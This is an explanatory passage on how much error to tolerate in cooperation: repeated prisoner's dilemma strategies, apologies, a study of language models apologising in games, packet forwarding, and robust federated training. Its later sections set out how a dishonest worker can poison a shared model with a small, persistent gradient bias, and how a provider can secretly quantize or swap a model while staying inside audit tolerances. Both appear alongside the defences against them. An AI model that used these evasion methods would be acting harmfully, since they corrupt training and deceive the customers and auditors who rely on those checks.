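Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" who could exploit DBS by playing tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defecting after mutual cooperation. DBS would treat these defections as noise, because the hypocrite soon follows the rule again and the count returns to zero. Without noise, a hypocrite who defected in every tenth round against a DBS that kept cooperating would average 3.2 points per round and DBS would average 2.7, compared with 3 each under mutual cooperation. A partner who knew the threshold could,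 in principle, break the rule four times for each time she followed it.

DBS was designed to distinguish accidents from a lasting change of strategy, but the hypocrite's strategy never changes. DBS misses the hypocrite because it never checks whether the deviations it excuses are more frequent than noise would explain. With 10% noise, a hypocrite who tried to defect in every tenth round would deviate from cooperation in about 18% of rounds. Over 200 rounds, that is about 36 deviations instead of the expected 20, a difference of more than three standard deviations, so a simple count would usually expose her. In a footnote to the longer version of their paper, Au and Nau say that a statistical test would weigh the evidence better than their count of violations.

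### How people judge their partners' mistakes

In the experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, where each move had a 1/8 chance of flipping, many participants wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. They began to defect only after two or three. They seem to have looked for runs of defections rather than kept a tally. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested for strategies that cooperate until the partner's share of defections passes a threshold, and found no significant use of them. The games lasted only about eight rounds on average, so participants would not have learned much from a tally.

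Giving a partner the benefit of the doubt made much more sense when the defection followed cooperation than when it came in the first round. In the treatment with the highest benefit from cooperation, where b was four times c, Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 23% of participants always defected. Suppose that everyone else meant to cooperate at the start. By Bayes' rule, a partner who defected in the first round then had a 68% chance of being a constant defector. The chance was 23% if the partner had cooperated once before defecting, and 4% if the partner had cooperated twice.

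Doubt about intentions cannot explain all of the leniency. At this benefit level, participants overlooked a first defection 77% of the time when the error rate was 1/16 and 66% of the time when it was 1/8. They still overlooked it 42% of the time when there were no errors and every defection was deliberate. Some of them may have wanted to avoid a feud.

In these games, a player who used the lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats would have lost about 2 points more per interaction to a constant defector than one who used tit-for-tat. Whether leniency was worthwhile overall depended on the other partners. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each strategy would have fared against the mix of strategies that participants used. The table shows the average points per interaction for the lowest and highest benefit levels.

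| | b = 1.5c | b = 4c |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 29.0 |
| Always defect | 3.7 | 21.0 |

When the benefit was high, tit-for-two-tats gained more by avoiding feuds with cooperative partners than it lost to the 23% who always defected. When the benefit was low, always defecting was the most profitable strategy, and 29% of participants used it. Participants were also much less lenient in that treatment, overlooking 17% of first defections according to the paper's text, or 29% according to its table, compared with 63–67% in the other treatments with the same error rate.

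A few participants reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the defections on error. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that at most 2% of participants in any treatment used the simplest version of this strategy, cooperating once and then always defecting. None of these estimates differs significantly from zero, although the method can miss strategies that fewer than 5% of people use. Alternating between defection and cooperation, which exploits tit-for-two-tats, was equally rare.

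Participants had little to gain from exploiting leniency in these ways. In the three treatments where cooperation was sustainable, the most profitable strategies in the simulations opened with a defection and then played a lenient strategy. They earned about 5% more than the best cooperative strategy when the benefit b was twice the cost c, but less than 1% more at the two higher benefit levels. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that exploitative strategies may not fit people's intuitions about cooperation, and that participants had too little experience to discover such small gains.

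Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, ran the same game but showed participants what their partner had meant to do as well as what the partner had done. Of the 338 participants, 84 played in this condition. The others played with hidden intentions or without errors, and many of their results came from the earlier experiment. The benefit of cooperation was either 1.5 or 4 times its cost.

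When intentions are visible, nobody can pass off a defection as an accident, and Ben can respond to what Ann meant to do. The formula for the generosity limit then no longer needs the factor 1 − 2e, which allowed for noise, and becomes 1 − c/(δb). If the chance of continuing, δ, is 7/8 and b is 1.5 times c, Ben can forgive up to 24% of intended defections without making defection profitable. When intentions are hidden, the limit for the same values is slightly below zero, so even tit-for-tat cannot deter Ann. Rand and colleagues point out that in this case the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

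Participants who could see intentions cooperated significantly more than those who couldn't, and about as much as participants in games without errors. At the higher benefit level, Fudenberg and colleagues had found cooperation in 59% of rounds when intentions were hidden and 78% when there were no errors. Participants who could see intentions also used simpler strategies, most of which depended only on the previous round. Rand and colleagues conclude that many people in the earlier experiment had looked further back to work out what their partner intended.

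More than two-thirds of the participants who saw intentions ignored outcomes. At the lower benefit level, about 15% were punitive and treated a partner as cooperative only if the partner had both meant to cooperate and done so. They punished accidents even when they knew them to be accidents. At the higher benefit level, about 19% were tolerant and retaliated only when a partner had meant to defect and succeeded. They did not retaliate against an opportunist whose defection failed by chance, even though they had seen what she intended.

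Outside the laboratory, people seldom see a partner's intentions so clearly, though an excuse or a language model's written reasoning may give some evidence of them.

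## Apologies, contrition and compensation

If Ann defects against Ben, she can always say it was a mistake. Ben can't rely on her word alone, because she gains by saying it whether or not it is true.

### Why a free excuse carries no information

Among the 1,000 partners in the earlier example, 45 honest ones and 15 opportunists appear to defect in any one round. If all 60 say it was an accident, the chance that any one of them is an opportunist is still 25%.

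If only half of the opportunists made an excuse, hearing one would lower Ben's estimate to 14%. But those who kept quiet would reveal themselves as opportunists, so they would start making excuses too. Everyone ends up apologising, so hearing an apology doesn't change Ben's estimate.

Ben does learn something from an excuse he can check. Suppose partners can document four out of five accidents, with a doctor's note or a courier's receipt, and nobody can forge the proof. Of the 45 honest partners, 36 have proof. Five of the 15 opportunists really had an accident, and four of those five have proof. Four of the 40 partners with proof are therefore opportunists, so Ben's estimate that such a partner is an opportunist returns to 10%, its level before the defection. Of the 20 partners without proof, 11 are opportunists, or 55%.

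### What an apology has to cost

Where Ben can check nothing, he can ask for a payment instead. Suppose he plays tit-for-tat but skips his retaliation if Ann pays him a price p after a defection. A deliberate defection gains her c, so she comes out behind if p is greater than c. Retaliation would cost her b in the next round, worth δb today, so she prefers to pay as long as p is less than δb. The price therefore works if

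c < p < δb,

which is between 1 and 2.7 in the running example with δ = 0.9.

If the price of an apology is 1.5, an honest Ann who defects by mistake pays it to avoid losing 2.7. An opportunist who defected on purpose would pay for the same reason, so Ben cannot tell the two apart by watching who pays. But the price deters the opportunist from defecting in the first place, because defecting and paying would leave her 0.5 worse off than cooperating. All the apologies Ben receives therefore come from people who made a mistake. As in Green and Porter's cartel, honest players have to pay because opportunists would otherwise defect.

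If the price of an apology is below the range, Ann gains by defecting and apologising in every round. At a price of 0.5, this earns her 2.5 per round instead of 2 and leaves Ben with −0.5. If the price is above the range, nobody apologises. Deliberate defection still loses Ann 1.7 because Ben retaliates, but he also retaliates after honest mistakes, so the option to apologise achieves nothing.

The range exists only if c is less than δb, which is also the condition for tit-for-tat to deter a defection, so an apology cannot deter more than the punishment it replaces. If Ann defects in a round where the stakes are five times as high, she gains 5, which is more than she would pay to avoid an ordinary round of retaliation. To deter her, Ben would have to threaten something worse, such as ending the relationship, which would lower her payoff by 18.

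The upper limit also assumes that Ann would accept the retaliation without retaliating in turn. If the alternative to apologising is the endless alternating feud between two tit-for-tat players, she loses about 9.9 by not apologising and would pay up to that much. Ben lost 3 when she defected, so if the alternative is only a single round of retaliation, even the most Ann would pay does not fully compensate him.

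Perception errors raise the minimum price. If Ben misreads 10% of moves, Ann has a 10% chance of having to pay when she cooperates and a 90% chance when she defects, so defecting raises her chance of paying by only 80 percentage points. The price must then exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. In general, the minimum is c divided by this increase in the chance of paying, which is why the fine for a dirty shelf had to be 5. Once the error rate passes about 31%, the minimum exceeds the upper limit of 2.7, so no price works.

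The calculation also assumes that Ben keeps his word and that both players agree about whether a defection happened. If only Ben sees the signal, he can invent defections and collect a payment for each. Ann could burn the money instead of giving it to him, which removes his reason to lie, but then the pair loses it. A round of retaliation lowers the pair's joint payoff by 1.8 in present value, so burning a larger payment wastes more than the punishment it prevents.

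### Paying by accepting retaliation

Ann can also compensate Ben by letting him defect once without retaliating. Contrite tit-for-tat makes this a rule. Each player starts in good standing. A player who defects when the rule calls for cooperation falls into bad standing, and regains good standing by cooperating once. Players defect when they are in good standing and their partner is not, and otherwise cooperate. A player who punishes a partner in bad standing therefore stays in good standing.

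Here is what happens between two contrite players when Ann's hand slips in round 3, and when she cooperates but Ben sees a defection:

| Round | Ann slips: Ann, Ben | Ben misreads her: Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | defects by mistake, cooperates | cooperates, cooperates |
| 4 | cooperates, defects | cooperates, defects |
| 5 | cooperates, cooperates | defects, cooperates |
| 6 | cooperates, cooperates | cooperates, defects |
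| 7 | cooperates, cooperates | defects, cooperates |

After Ann slips, both players know that she is in bad standing. She cooperates in round 4 while Ben defects in return, and then both go back to cooperating.

If Ann only pretends to slip, she goes through the same two rounds and ends up 1.7 worse off, as with any single defection that tit-for-tat punishes. In a student paper, *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, Timmermans (2021) argues without discounting that exploiting a partner once and being exploited once in return must yield a lower total payoff than two rounds of mutual cooperation. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, she would get 2 instead of 4. Ben treats real and feigned slips alike, so he doesn't have to judge whether she meant it.

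Contrition deters deliberate defection better than generosity does, while sustaining as much cooperation. When all errors are slips in execution, two contrite players intend to cooperate in (1 + e)/(1 + 2e) of rounds, where e is the accident rate. This is the same share as for two generous tit-for-tat players with g = 0.5, and it equals 92% at an accident rate of 10%. But at δ = 0.9, a defection lowers Ann's payoff by only 0.08 against the generous player, compared with about 1.1 against the contrite one. The generous player gives up some retaliation to end feuds, whereas a contrite pair can end them without doing so because both players agree on who owes whom.

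Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. They found that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective among players who have not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat is even better at restoring cooperation quickly, without the risk of exploitation. They also tested Pavlov, which switches its move whenever its last payoff was low, and found that it did not do well against a variety of opponents. Against a constant defector, for example, Pavlov earns −1 by cooperating, switches to defection, earns 0, and switches back, so it gives the defector 3 points every other round.

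The right-hand column of the table shows where contrition fails. Ben thinks Ann owes him a round, and Ann thinks she has done nothing wrong. When he defects in round 4, she puts him in bad standing and punishes him in round 5. He thinks the punishment is unprovoked and retaliates in round 6. Each believes the other is in the wrong, so neither is contrite, and they play exactly as two ordinary tit-for-tat players would. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, likewise report that the rule is much better than tit-for-tat at overcoming errors of execution between players who both use it, but is vulnerable to errors of perception.

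The players need to agree on what happened, even if they are wrong. If a guest leaves a mess on Ann's shelf, and she and her flatmate Ben both treat a dirty shelf as a defection by its owner, she can accept a round of retaliation for something she didn't do, and cooperation resumes. Under private monitoring they have no shared record, and both can exploit that. Ann can defect and insist that she cooperated, which is another excuse that carries no penalty, and Ben can defect and claim to be punishing her. If she is contrite and always takes his word for what he saw, he can do this in every round, earning 3 each time while she gets −1. His defections then pass for justified retaliation, which protects them better than an accident would.

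### Apology in an evolving population

The lower limit on the price also appears when players don't calculate it but tend to imitate others who earn more. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) simulates a population of 100 such players, who meet in pairs for a repeated donation game lasting ten rounds on average. Before the first round, a player can propose an agreement to cooperate throughout, at a small set-up cost, and the other can accept or refuse. A player who defects under the agreement owes the other a fine, and the agreement ends. Players sometimes make a move they didn't intend.

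When players cannot apologize, the most successful ones propose an agreement, cooperate while it lasts, and defect for the rest of the game once it breaks. This revenge does better than leaving, and usually better than returning to tit-for-tat. But each accidental defection destroys an agreement that both sides wanted to keep.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player who has defected pay the partner an amount γ (gamma) to continue the agreement. In most of their simulations c was 1, b was 2 and the fine was 4. When γ was at least c, the most successful players proposed agreements, cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and accepted the same apology from others. They were most common when γ was between c and the fine. At a 10% error rate they remained the most successful until γ reached about 7, after which players who took revenge did better again.

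When the apology cost γ was below c, players who entered agreements in order to break them came to dominate. They defected in every round and apologised each time, as Ann did when her apologies cost 0.5. This led to less cooperation than when nobody could apologise and players took revenge without forgiving.

An honest player who meets such a fake pays c in each round to help someone who gives nothing back, and receives γ as an apology, so the honest player profits from every betrayal if γ exceeds c. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues show that, when there are no errors and everybody apologises, honest proposers have the advantage over fake proposers if γ > c. Against fakes who wait for others to propose, the condition is γ > c + 3ε/4, where ε is the cost of setting up the agreement, because the honest player then bears all of that cost. With their value of ε = 0.25, the threshold rises from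 1 to about 1.19.

The upper limit is far above 2.7, even though b is smaller, because refusing to apologise has worse consequences here. A player who refuses pays the fine and usually loses all the cooperation that would have followed. The model guarantees that players pay the fine, but Ann and Ben would have to enforce it themselves.

In another version, players chose both how much to pay and how much to demand before forgiving. Those who demanded more than they were willing to pay always did badly. Apology mattered most when errors were frequent, and less when the benefit of cooperation was small compared with its cost.

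### What an apology costs people

A spoken apology can harm the person who makes it even when no money changes hands. Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, models people who differ in two hidden ways. For Ann, these might be how reliable she is and how much she cares about Ben. If she says that a lost parcel was her fault, she may persuade him that she cares, but she also admits to being careless. Whether the admission makes her apology credible depends on whether an opportunist would mind it less than she does.

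Ho's theory predicts more apologies in long relationships, early in relationships and between well-matched partners. The running example suggests why the first two might hold. When the next round matters more, δb is higher and Ann will give up more to avoid retaliation. A defection does the most damage to her reputation at the start, when it raises Ben's suspicion from 10% to 25%. After 99 rounds with five defections, a sixth raises it only from about 0.1% to 0.2%, so she has little to repair. Ho also ran a version of the trust game, in which one person hands money to another who may return some of it, and found that communication mattered.

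Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, used the theory to design an experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. Apologies worked or backfired depending on how the company made them, and the most effective ones came with something of monetary value. This fits the idea that a cost makes an apology credible, though customers may also like receiving money. Unhappy customers can stop using Uber, but the experiment didn't involve anyone defecting on purpose and pretending otherwise.

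### Apologies by language models

Language models apologise readily, and a partner might want to know what their apologies predict. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (November 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 in a prisoner's dilemma. The study contains 8,640 game records, each with two copies of the same model.

The experimenters told the models how a round had ended instead of having them play it, and used each of the four possible outcomes equally often. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of at most 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust. Both copies saw all of this before choosing their next moves, which ended the record. In 480 records the models knew only the latest outcome. In another 7,680 they also learned what had supposedly happened one round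 earlier, including who had apologised. The remaining 480 tested compensation.

These games had no noise. A typical prompt told the model that it had chosen the defecting option, so there was no accident to blame. The experiment therefore bears directly on whether an apology predicts cooperation, but only indirectly on disguised defection.

The table covers apologies that cost nothing. Its first two columns come from the records without history, and its last two combine the records with and without history.

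| | Apologised after defecting on a cooperator | Apologised after the partner defected on it | Cooperated after apologising for its own defection | Partner cooperated after that apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 20% | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | nearly always | rarely | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | nearly always | rarely | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 48% | 21% |

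GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised when they had defected, and rarely otherwise. After apologising, they almost always cooperated. The copies they had exploited were much less forgiving. Mistral apologised as often for its partner's defection as for its own. In all 30 records without history where its partner had exploited it, both copies apologised and then defected.

Claude's apologies depended heavily on who had apologised in the previous round. After defecting on a cooperator, it apologised about 70% of the time if both copies had apologised in that round, but only 23% if it alone had. It also apologised after some rounds of mutual cooperation, but only under the harshest payoffs, where cooperating still brought each side a sizeable penalty.

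Claude's apologies carried some information, although a free apology should carry none if everyone uses it to their own advantage. After defecting on a cooperator, Claude cooperated in 73% of the records where it apologised and 41% of those where it did not. After mutual defection, the figures were 79% and 51%. Mistral showed the opposite pattern after mutual defection, cooperating 49% of the time when it had apologised and 94% when it had not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so consistently after defecting that there are almost no records without an apology to compare with. A partner would therefore need to know which model it was dealing with to learn anything from an apology.

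Ufeoshi and colleagues stress that these are associations. The models chose when to apologise, so whatever led a model to apologise may also have led it to cooperate.

In the compensation experiment, a model that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. No model did so after a round in which it had cooperated. After defecting on a cooperator, they behaved as follows:

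| | Paid compensation | Average payment | Cooperated after paying | Partner cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini's results are the clearest sign that payment may matter to the recipient. Gemini cooperated after all 30 of its apologies. Its partner cooperated after all eight that came with a payment but defected after 18 of the 22 that did not. Claude's results suggest the opposite, since both copies cooperated in 56% of the records where it apologised without paying, compared with 21% where it paid. Mistral was the only model that also paid after mutual defection. It paid an average of 2 points, and both copies then defected again in 21 of 30 records.

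Many of these payments were large enough by the price formula. Under two of the three sets of payoffs, defecting on a cooperator saved a player 2 penalty points and a round of retaliation would have added 8, so with δ = 0.9 a credible payment lay between 2 and 7.2. Under the third, harshest set, both numbers were 5, so no payment was credible for any δ below 1. Claude and Mistral also cooperated least after apologising under this set. But the models had little reason to treat a payment as a real sacrifice, because the transferred points appeared in the next prompt and had no further effect before the game ended one move later.

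Some of the mismatches between what models said and what they did may come from confusing the option labels. Each prompt labelled defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing Option A. In the compensation experiment, Mistral apologised in all 30 records where its partner had exploited it, expressed a wish to rebuild trust, and urged both sides to choose Option A. It then chose Option A every time, while its partner cooperated in 21 of the 30. To the partner, this would look like an apology used to set up a defection, but Mistral could equally have confused the two labels and done what it said it would do. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore do not treat a mismatch between a model's words and its next move as evidence of deception or insincerity.

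## Error tolerance in computer protocols

Engineers who design computer protocols also have to decide how many failures to excuse. They usually set this tolerance as a number, which makes it easier to work out what harm a wrong setting does and who benefits from it.

### Forwarding a neighbour's packets

In a radio network with no central transmitter, devices pass data from one neighbour to the next in small units called packets. Forwarding a packet takes energy, as the survey *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) points out, so a selfish device can save its battery by dropping other devices' packets while they keep forwarding its own.

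After Ann hands Ben a packet, she listens for his radio to send it on. She may miss this because another signal collides with his, or because her own radio is slow to switch from sending to listening. A packet that he forwarded then looks like one he dropped. Suppose the opposite error never happens. If Ben drops a share p of her packets and she fails to hear a share e of the ones he forwards, the share that appears dropped is

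p + (1 − p)e.

Milan, Jaramillo and Srikant (2012), in *Achieving Cooperation in Multihop Wireless Networks of Selfish Nodes*, a paper that dates from a 2006 workshop, studied how to get selfish devices to cooperate. In this setting, generous tit-for-tat works with rates instead of single moves. Ann takes the share of her packets that Ben appeared to drop, subtracts a tolerance threshold a, and drops the remaining share of his packets in the next period. With a loss rate e of 10%, and enough packets per period for chance to average out, the threshold has these effects:

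| Tolerance threshold | Share that two honest devices end up dropping | Share that a selfish device can drop unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 50% | 0% |
| 8% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 12% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 15% | 0% | 5.6% |

With a threshold a of 8% and a loss rate e of 10%, each device measures the other's drop rate as 10% and responds by dropping 2% of its packets. Each then measures 11.8% and drops 3.8%, and this continues until both drop 1 − a/e, or 20%. If the threshold is above the loss rate, a selfish device can drop (a − e)/(1 − e) of its neighbour's packets without being punished. The rule therefore works properly only if the threshold equals the loss rate, which changes as devices move and traffic rises.

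In 2007, Jaramillo and Srikant proposed a rule called DARWIN that doesn't need the exact loss rate. It extends the idea of contrite tit-for-tat from moves to rates. For each device, take the share of packets it appeared to drop, subtract the share that the rule told it to drop, and call the result q. In the next period, Ann drops this share of Ben's packets, or none if the number is negative:

s(q of Ben − q of Ann),

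where s sets the severity of the punishment. If both devices are honest, collisions raise both values of q to e. The difference is zero, so both keep forwarding everything, whatever the loss rate is.

Suppose Ann drops 10% of Ben's packets for one period, with e = 10% and s = 2. With b = 3 and c = 1 as before, she saves 0.1 per packet. Ben then drops 18% of hers, which costs her 0.54 per packet, and she accepts this without retaliating. He drops 3.6% in the period after that and 0.7% in the next, so the punishment dies out. This happens whenever s is below 1/e, so with s = 2 the engineer only needs to know that the loss rate is under 50%.

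The rule relies on the two devices having equal loss rates. If Ben misses 15% of Ann's transmissions and she misses 10% of his, he ends up permanently dropping 12.5% of her packets, although both are honest. Ann also needs to know how Ben perceived her, so the devices have to exchange observations, and Ben could exaggerate what he saw. The 2015 survey describes a related forwarding game in which devices have no incentive to report their private information honestly.

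*Efficient Packet Transmission in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks with Partially Informed Nodes* (2020) reports simulations of 50 devices that show problems with both generosity and estimation. Under generous tit-for-tat, the share of packets forwarded fell as the number of selfish devices rose, reaching about 50% when all were selfish. Under another scheme, ICARUS, devices that misread each other's actions made poor estimates of how much their neighbours forwarded and punished neighbours that had done nothing wrong. The paper's own scheme, SARA, kept forwarding high regardless of how many devices were selfish.

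### Training a model on other people's updates

Several organisations can train one AI model without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to many computers, called workers. Each worker uses a random batch of its own data to calculate a gradient, which indicates how to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The server combines these gradients, updates the model and starts another round.

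Gradients from honest workers differ because each worker draws different examples, so the server cannot tell from one unusual gradient whether a worker is dishonest or drew an unusual batch. A dishonest worker can gain influence over the finished model, whereas a selfish radio only saves energy.

A single extreme gradient can distort an average, so many servers use the median or another rule that limits the effect of outliers. These rules still allow any gradient within the normal spread. Suppose that, along one direction, honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1, and a dishonest worker adds a bias of 0.3 in every round. Honest gradients deviate by more than 0.3 about 76% of the time, so the bias doesn't stand out in any one round. But over 100 rounds the bias adds up to 30, while an honest worker's deviations typically add up to only about 10, because random deviations partly cancel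 and their sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a server needs some form of history to deal with such a bias. They considered any method that would give the same result if somebody shuffled the workers' names in each round, which includes every method that ignores earlier rounds. For every such method, there are training problems on which the error never falls below an amount proportional to

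fσ²/μ,

where f is the share of dishonest workers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how steeply the error rises away from the best model. More rounds of training don't remove this error.

Their remedy uses momentum, a common technique in which each worker sends a running average instead of its latest gradient:

new average = (1 − β) × latest gradient + β × old average.

With β = 0.99, the random part of an honest worker's average has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A dishonest worker can still send anything, but the honest averages are now so close together that a bias of 0.3 is more than four standard deviations from their centre. The server can detect the bias or limit its effect without punishing anybody.

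Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that some strict rules harm training when everyone is honest. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits from a dataset in which half the examples showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and the remaining digits were progressively rarer. Rules based on the median treated gradients from the rare digits as outliers. The models learned only the two most common digits and reached 75% accuracy.

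Their alternative, centred clipping, keeps every worker's contribution but limits how far each can pull the result from the previous round's, so an honest worker with unusual data still has some influence. This limit is the tolerance, and it should shrink as the noise in honest workers' contributions shrinks. Momentum reduces that noise.

They tested these methods by training an image classifier with 25 workers. Five workers were dishonest in most tests, and 11 were in one. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried. Centred clipping with momentum was almost as accurate as training without attackers, even against two attacks designed to accumulate over time.

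Protection still slows training. Ignoring constants, the error that Karimireddy and colleagues guarantee after T rounds with n workers is proportional to √(σ²(1/n + f)/T). With 25 workers and f = 20%, the guarantee requires six times as many rounds as it would if everyone were honest. The guarantee assumes that the same workers stay dishonest. If dishonest workers can take on new identities each round, no method can overcome the limit, so they suggest registering participants in advance.

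### Checking which AI model a provider runs

Customers who rent access to an AI model usually can't see what the provider runs. A provider can cut its costs by substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the promised one, which means storing its numbers less precisely. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 reduces the memory for those numbers by three-quarters.

A customer could try to catch this by running the same model on the same question and comparing answers. But computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the computer is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same question produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, even though the model always output the word with the highest probability.

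Their method, Token-DiFR, first removes a larger source of variation. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens. It gives each possible token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers, and an honest provider picks the same token as the verifier more than 98% of the time. When they disagree, the verifier calculates

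(total for the verifier's token) − (total for the provider's token).

Rounding usually changes which token is chosen only when two totals are nearly tied, so a different choice despite a larger gap is evidence of a different model or setting. A provider that deviates slightly may still produce the expected token more than 95% of the time, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the 1% false-positive rate Karvonen and colleagues used for their main comparisons, it typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler saving, in which the provider reduced the precision of only the model's working memory of the conversation.

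Detection became harder when the verifier had to tolerate more kinds of honest hardware. Karvonen and colleagues combined honest results for the model Qwen3-30B-A3B from two types of graphics processor, the A100 and the H200. The method then couldn't reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words, although it detected the same change within a few thousand tokens when the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and software.

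One piece of software that an honest provider might run differed from the reference about as much as the less precise working memory did. If the verifier accepted that software, a provider could save by using the less precise memory and remain within the tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left the software out of their main results. They say that users have to decide which differences to accept.

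In a second method, the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. With this record, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization with the same accuracy. A cheating provider would have to run the correct model to produce a convincing record, which would remove the saving. The record doesn't show whether the provider chose the tokens correctly, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods when certainty matters most.

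*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares tolerances based on theoretical maximum rounding errors with tolerances based on errors measured across four types of processor. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. The table shows how often deliberate changes altered a model's answer while staying within each tolerance, with ranges covering different target answers.

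| Tolerance | BERT-large (text) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed worst case | 15–59% | 0% | 6–13% |
| Worst case with over 99.9% confidence | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Three times the measured errors | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured tolerance caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.3%. A limit loose enough to prevent every false accusation would also allow errors that honest hardware hardly ever makes.

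A dishonest provider can also cheat on only some requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) presents a test that examines each request separately. The test flagged at least 1.3% of requests answered by a quantized model and more than 40% of those answered by a substitute model, at an estimated false-positive rate of no more than 1 in 100,000. If detections are independent, a verifier needs about 350 requests for a 99% chance of catching a provider that quantizes every time. Over the same number of requests, an honest provider has at most a 0.35% chance of triggering a false alarm.

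If the provider quantizes only one request in ten, the verifier needs about 3,500 requests, and the chance of a false alarm rises to 3.5%. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only thousands of requests and produced no false alarms.

Auditors who see only a provider's answers have to allow for differences in settings and hidden instructions as well as rounding. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers make different choices about both, usually without documenting them. It counts an audit as valid if the false-alarm rate is at most 10% for every honest provider in the evaluation.

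The most direct solution is to make honest calculations produce identical results, so that the verifier can reject any difference. But this works only if both sides use the same model, software and hardware. The verifier also still has to repeat the calculation.

vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, offer special modes meant to remove the variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the models' raw scores stayed identical when the programs grouped requests differently, split up prompts or reused earlier calculations. They compared these modes with their own system, Vosti. Across 784 comparisons per model and configuration, the following shares matched exactly:

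| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 36% | 10% |
| vLLM, special mode | 100% | 27% or 57% |
| SGLang, default | 34% | 17% |
| SGLang, special mode | 51% or 100% | 37% or 43% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% |

Where a cell has two figures, the result depended on which code performed one of the main calculations. A verifier who assumed that the special modes always worked would wrongly accuse honest providers. Qin and colleagues used formal proofs and tests to show that, under stated assumptions, their system gives identical results despite these variations.

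Removing the variation slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method from Thinking Machines Lab added about 61.5% overhead, which the SGLang team later reduced to about 34%. Vosti produced text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's special modes, but more slowly than SGLang's or either program's default mode. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text quickly, then checking it with a fixed calculation method before releasing it to the user. Most of the overhead then falls on the requests that need identical results.

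### Less noise or harsher punishment

A harsher penalty for crossing a threshold does not deter deviations below it. A radio that can drop 5.6% of packets without crossing the threshold can keep doing so however severe the punishment for dropping more. Reducing the noise lets the engineer lower the threshold without accusing more honest participants. With a threshold of three standard deviations and a record of 1,000 rounds, cutting the accident rate from 5% to 1% reduces the room for deliberate defections from about 21 to about nine.

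The resources needed to reduce noise depend on its source. In shared training, larger batches make honest gradients more alike but require more computation, whereas momentum averages gradients the workers have already calculated. Keeping AI calculations identical can be expensive because it limits how efficiently a provider uses its hardware.

Noise can be much easier to remove when someone prepares a file once and many people use it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied quantized models that people download to run on their own computers. Preparing the same model on different computers can produce slightly different files, so someone who alters a file on purpose can pass the change off as normal variation. In their tests, a verifier who allowed for this variation could miss some kinds of small, scattered changes affecting up to about 0.2% of the model's numbers,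 or 16 million in a model with eight billion. The verifier could miss more if they had to allow for a wider range of computers.

Liu and Tsai found that changing one setting in the software that builds the quantization program made the quantized model files identical on every platform they tested. The change worsened the model's predictions of text by only about 0.06%. A verifier who starts from the same inputs can then treat any difference as evidence of tampering, with no allowance for noise. But the setting isn't the default, and none of the 198 popular model collections they examined recorded the full build environment that a verifier would need to recreate its files.

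## Whether learning algorithms find the exploit

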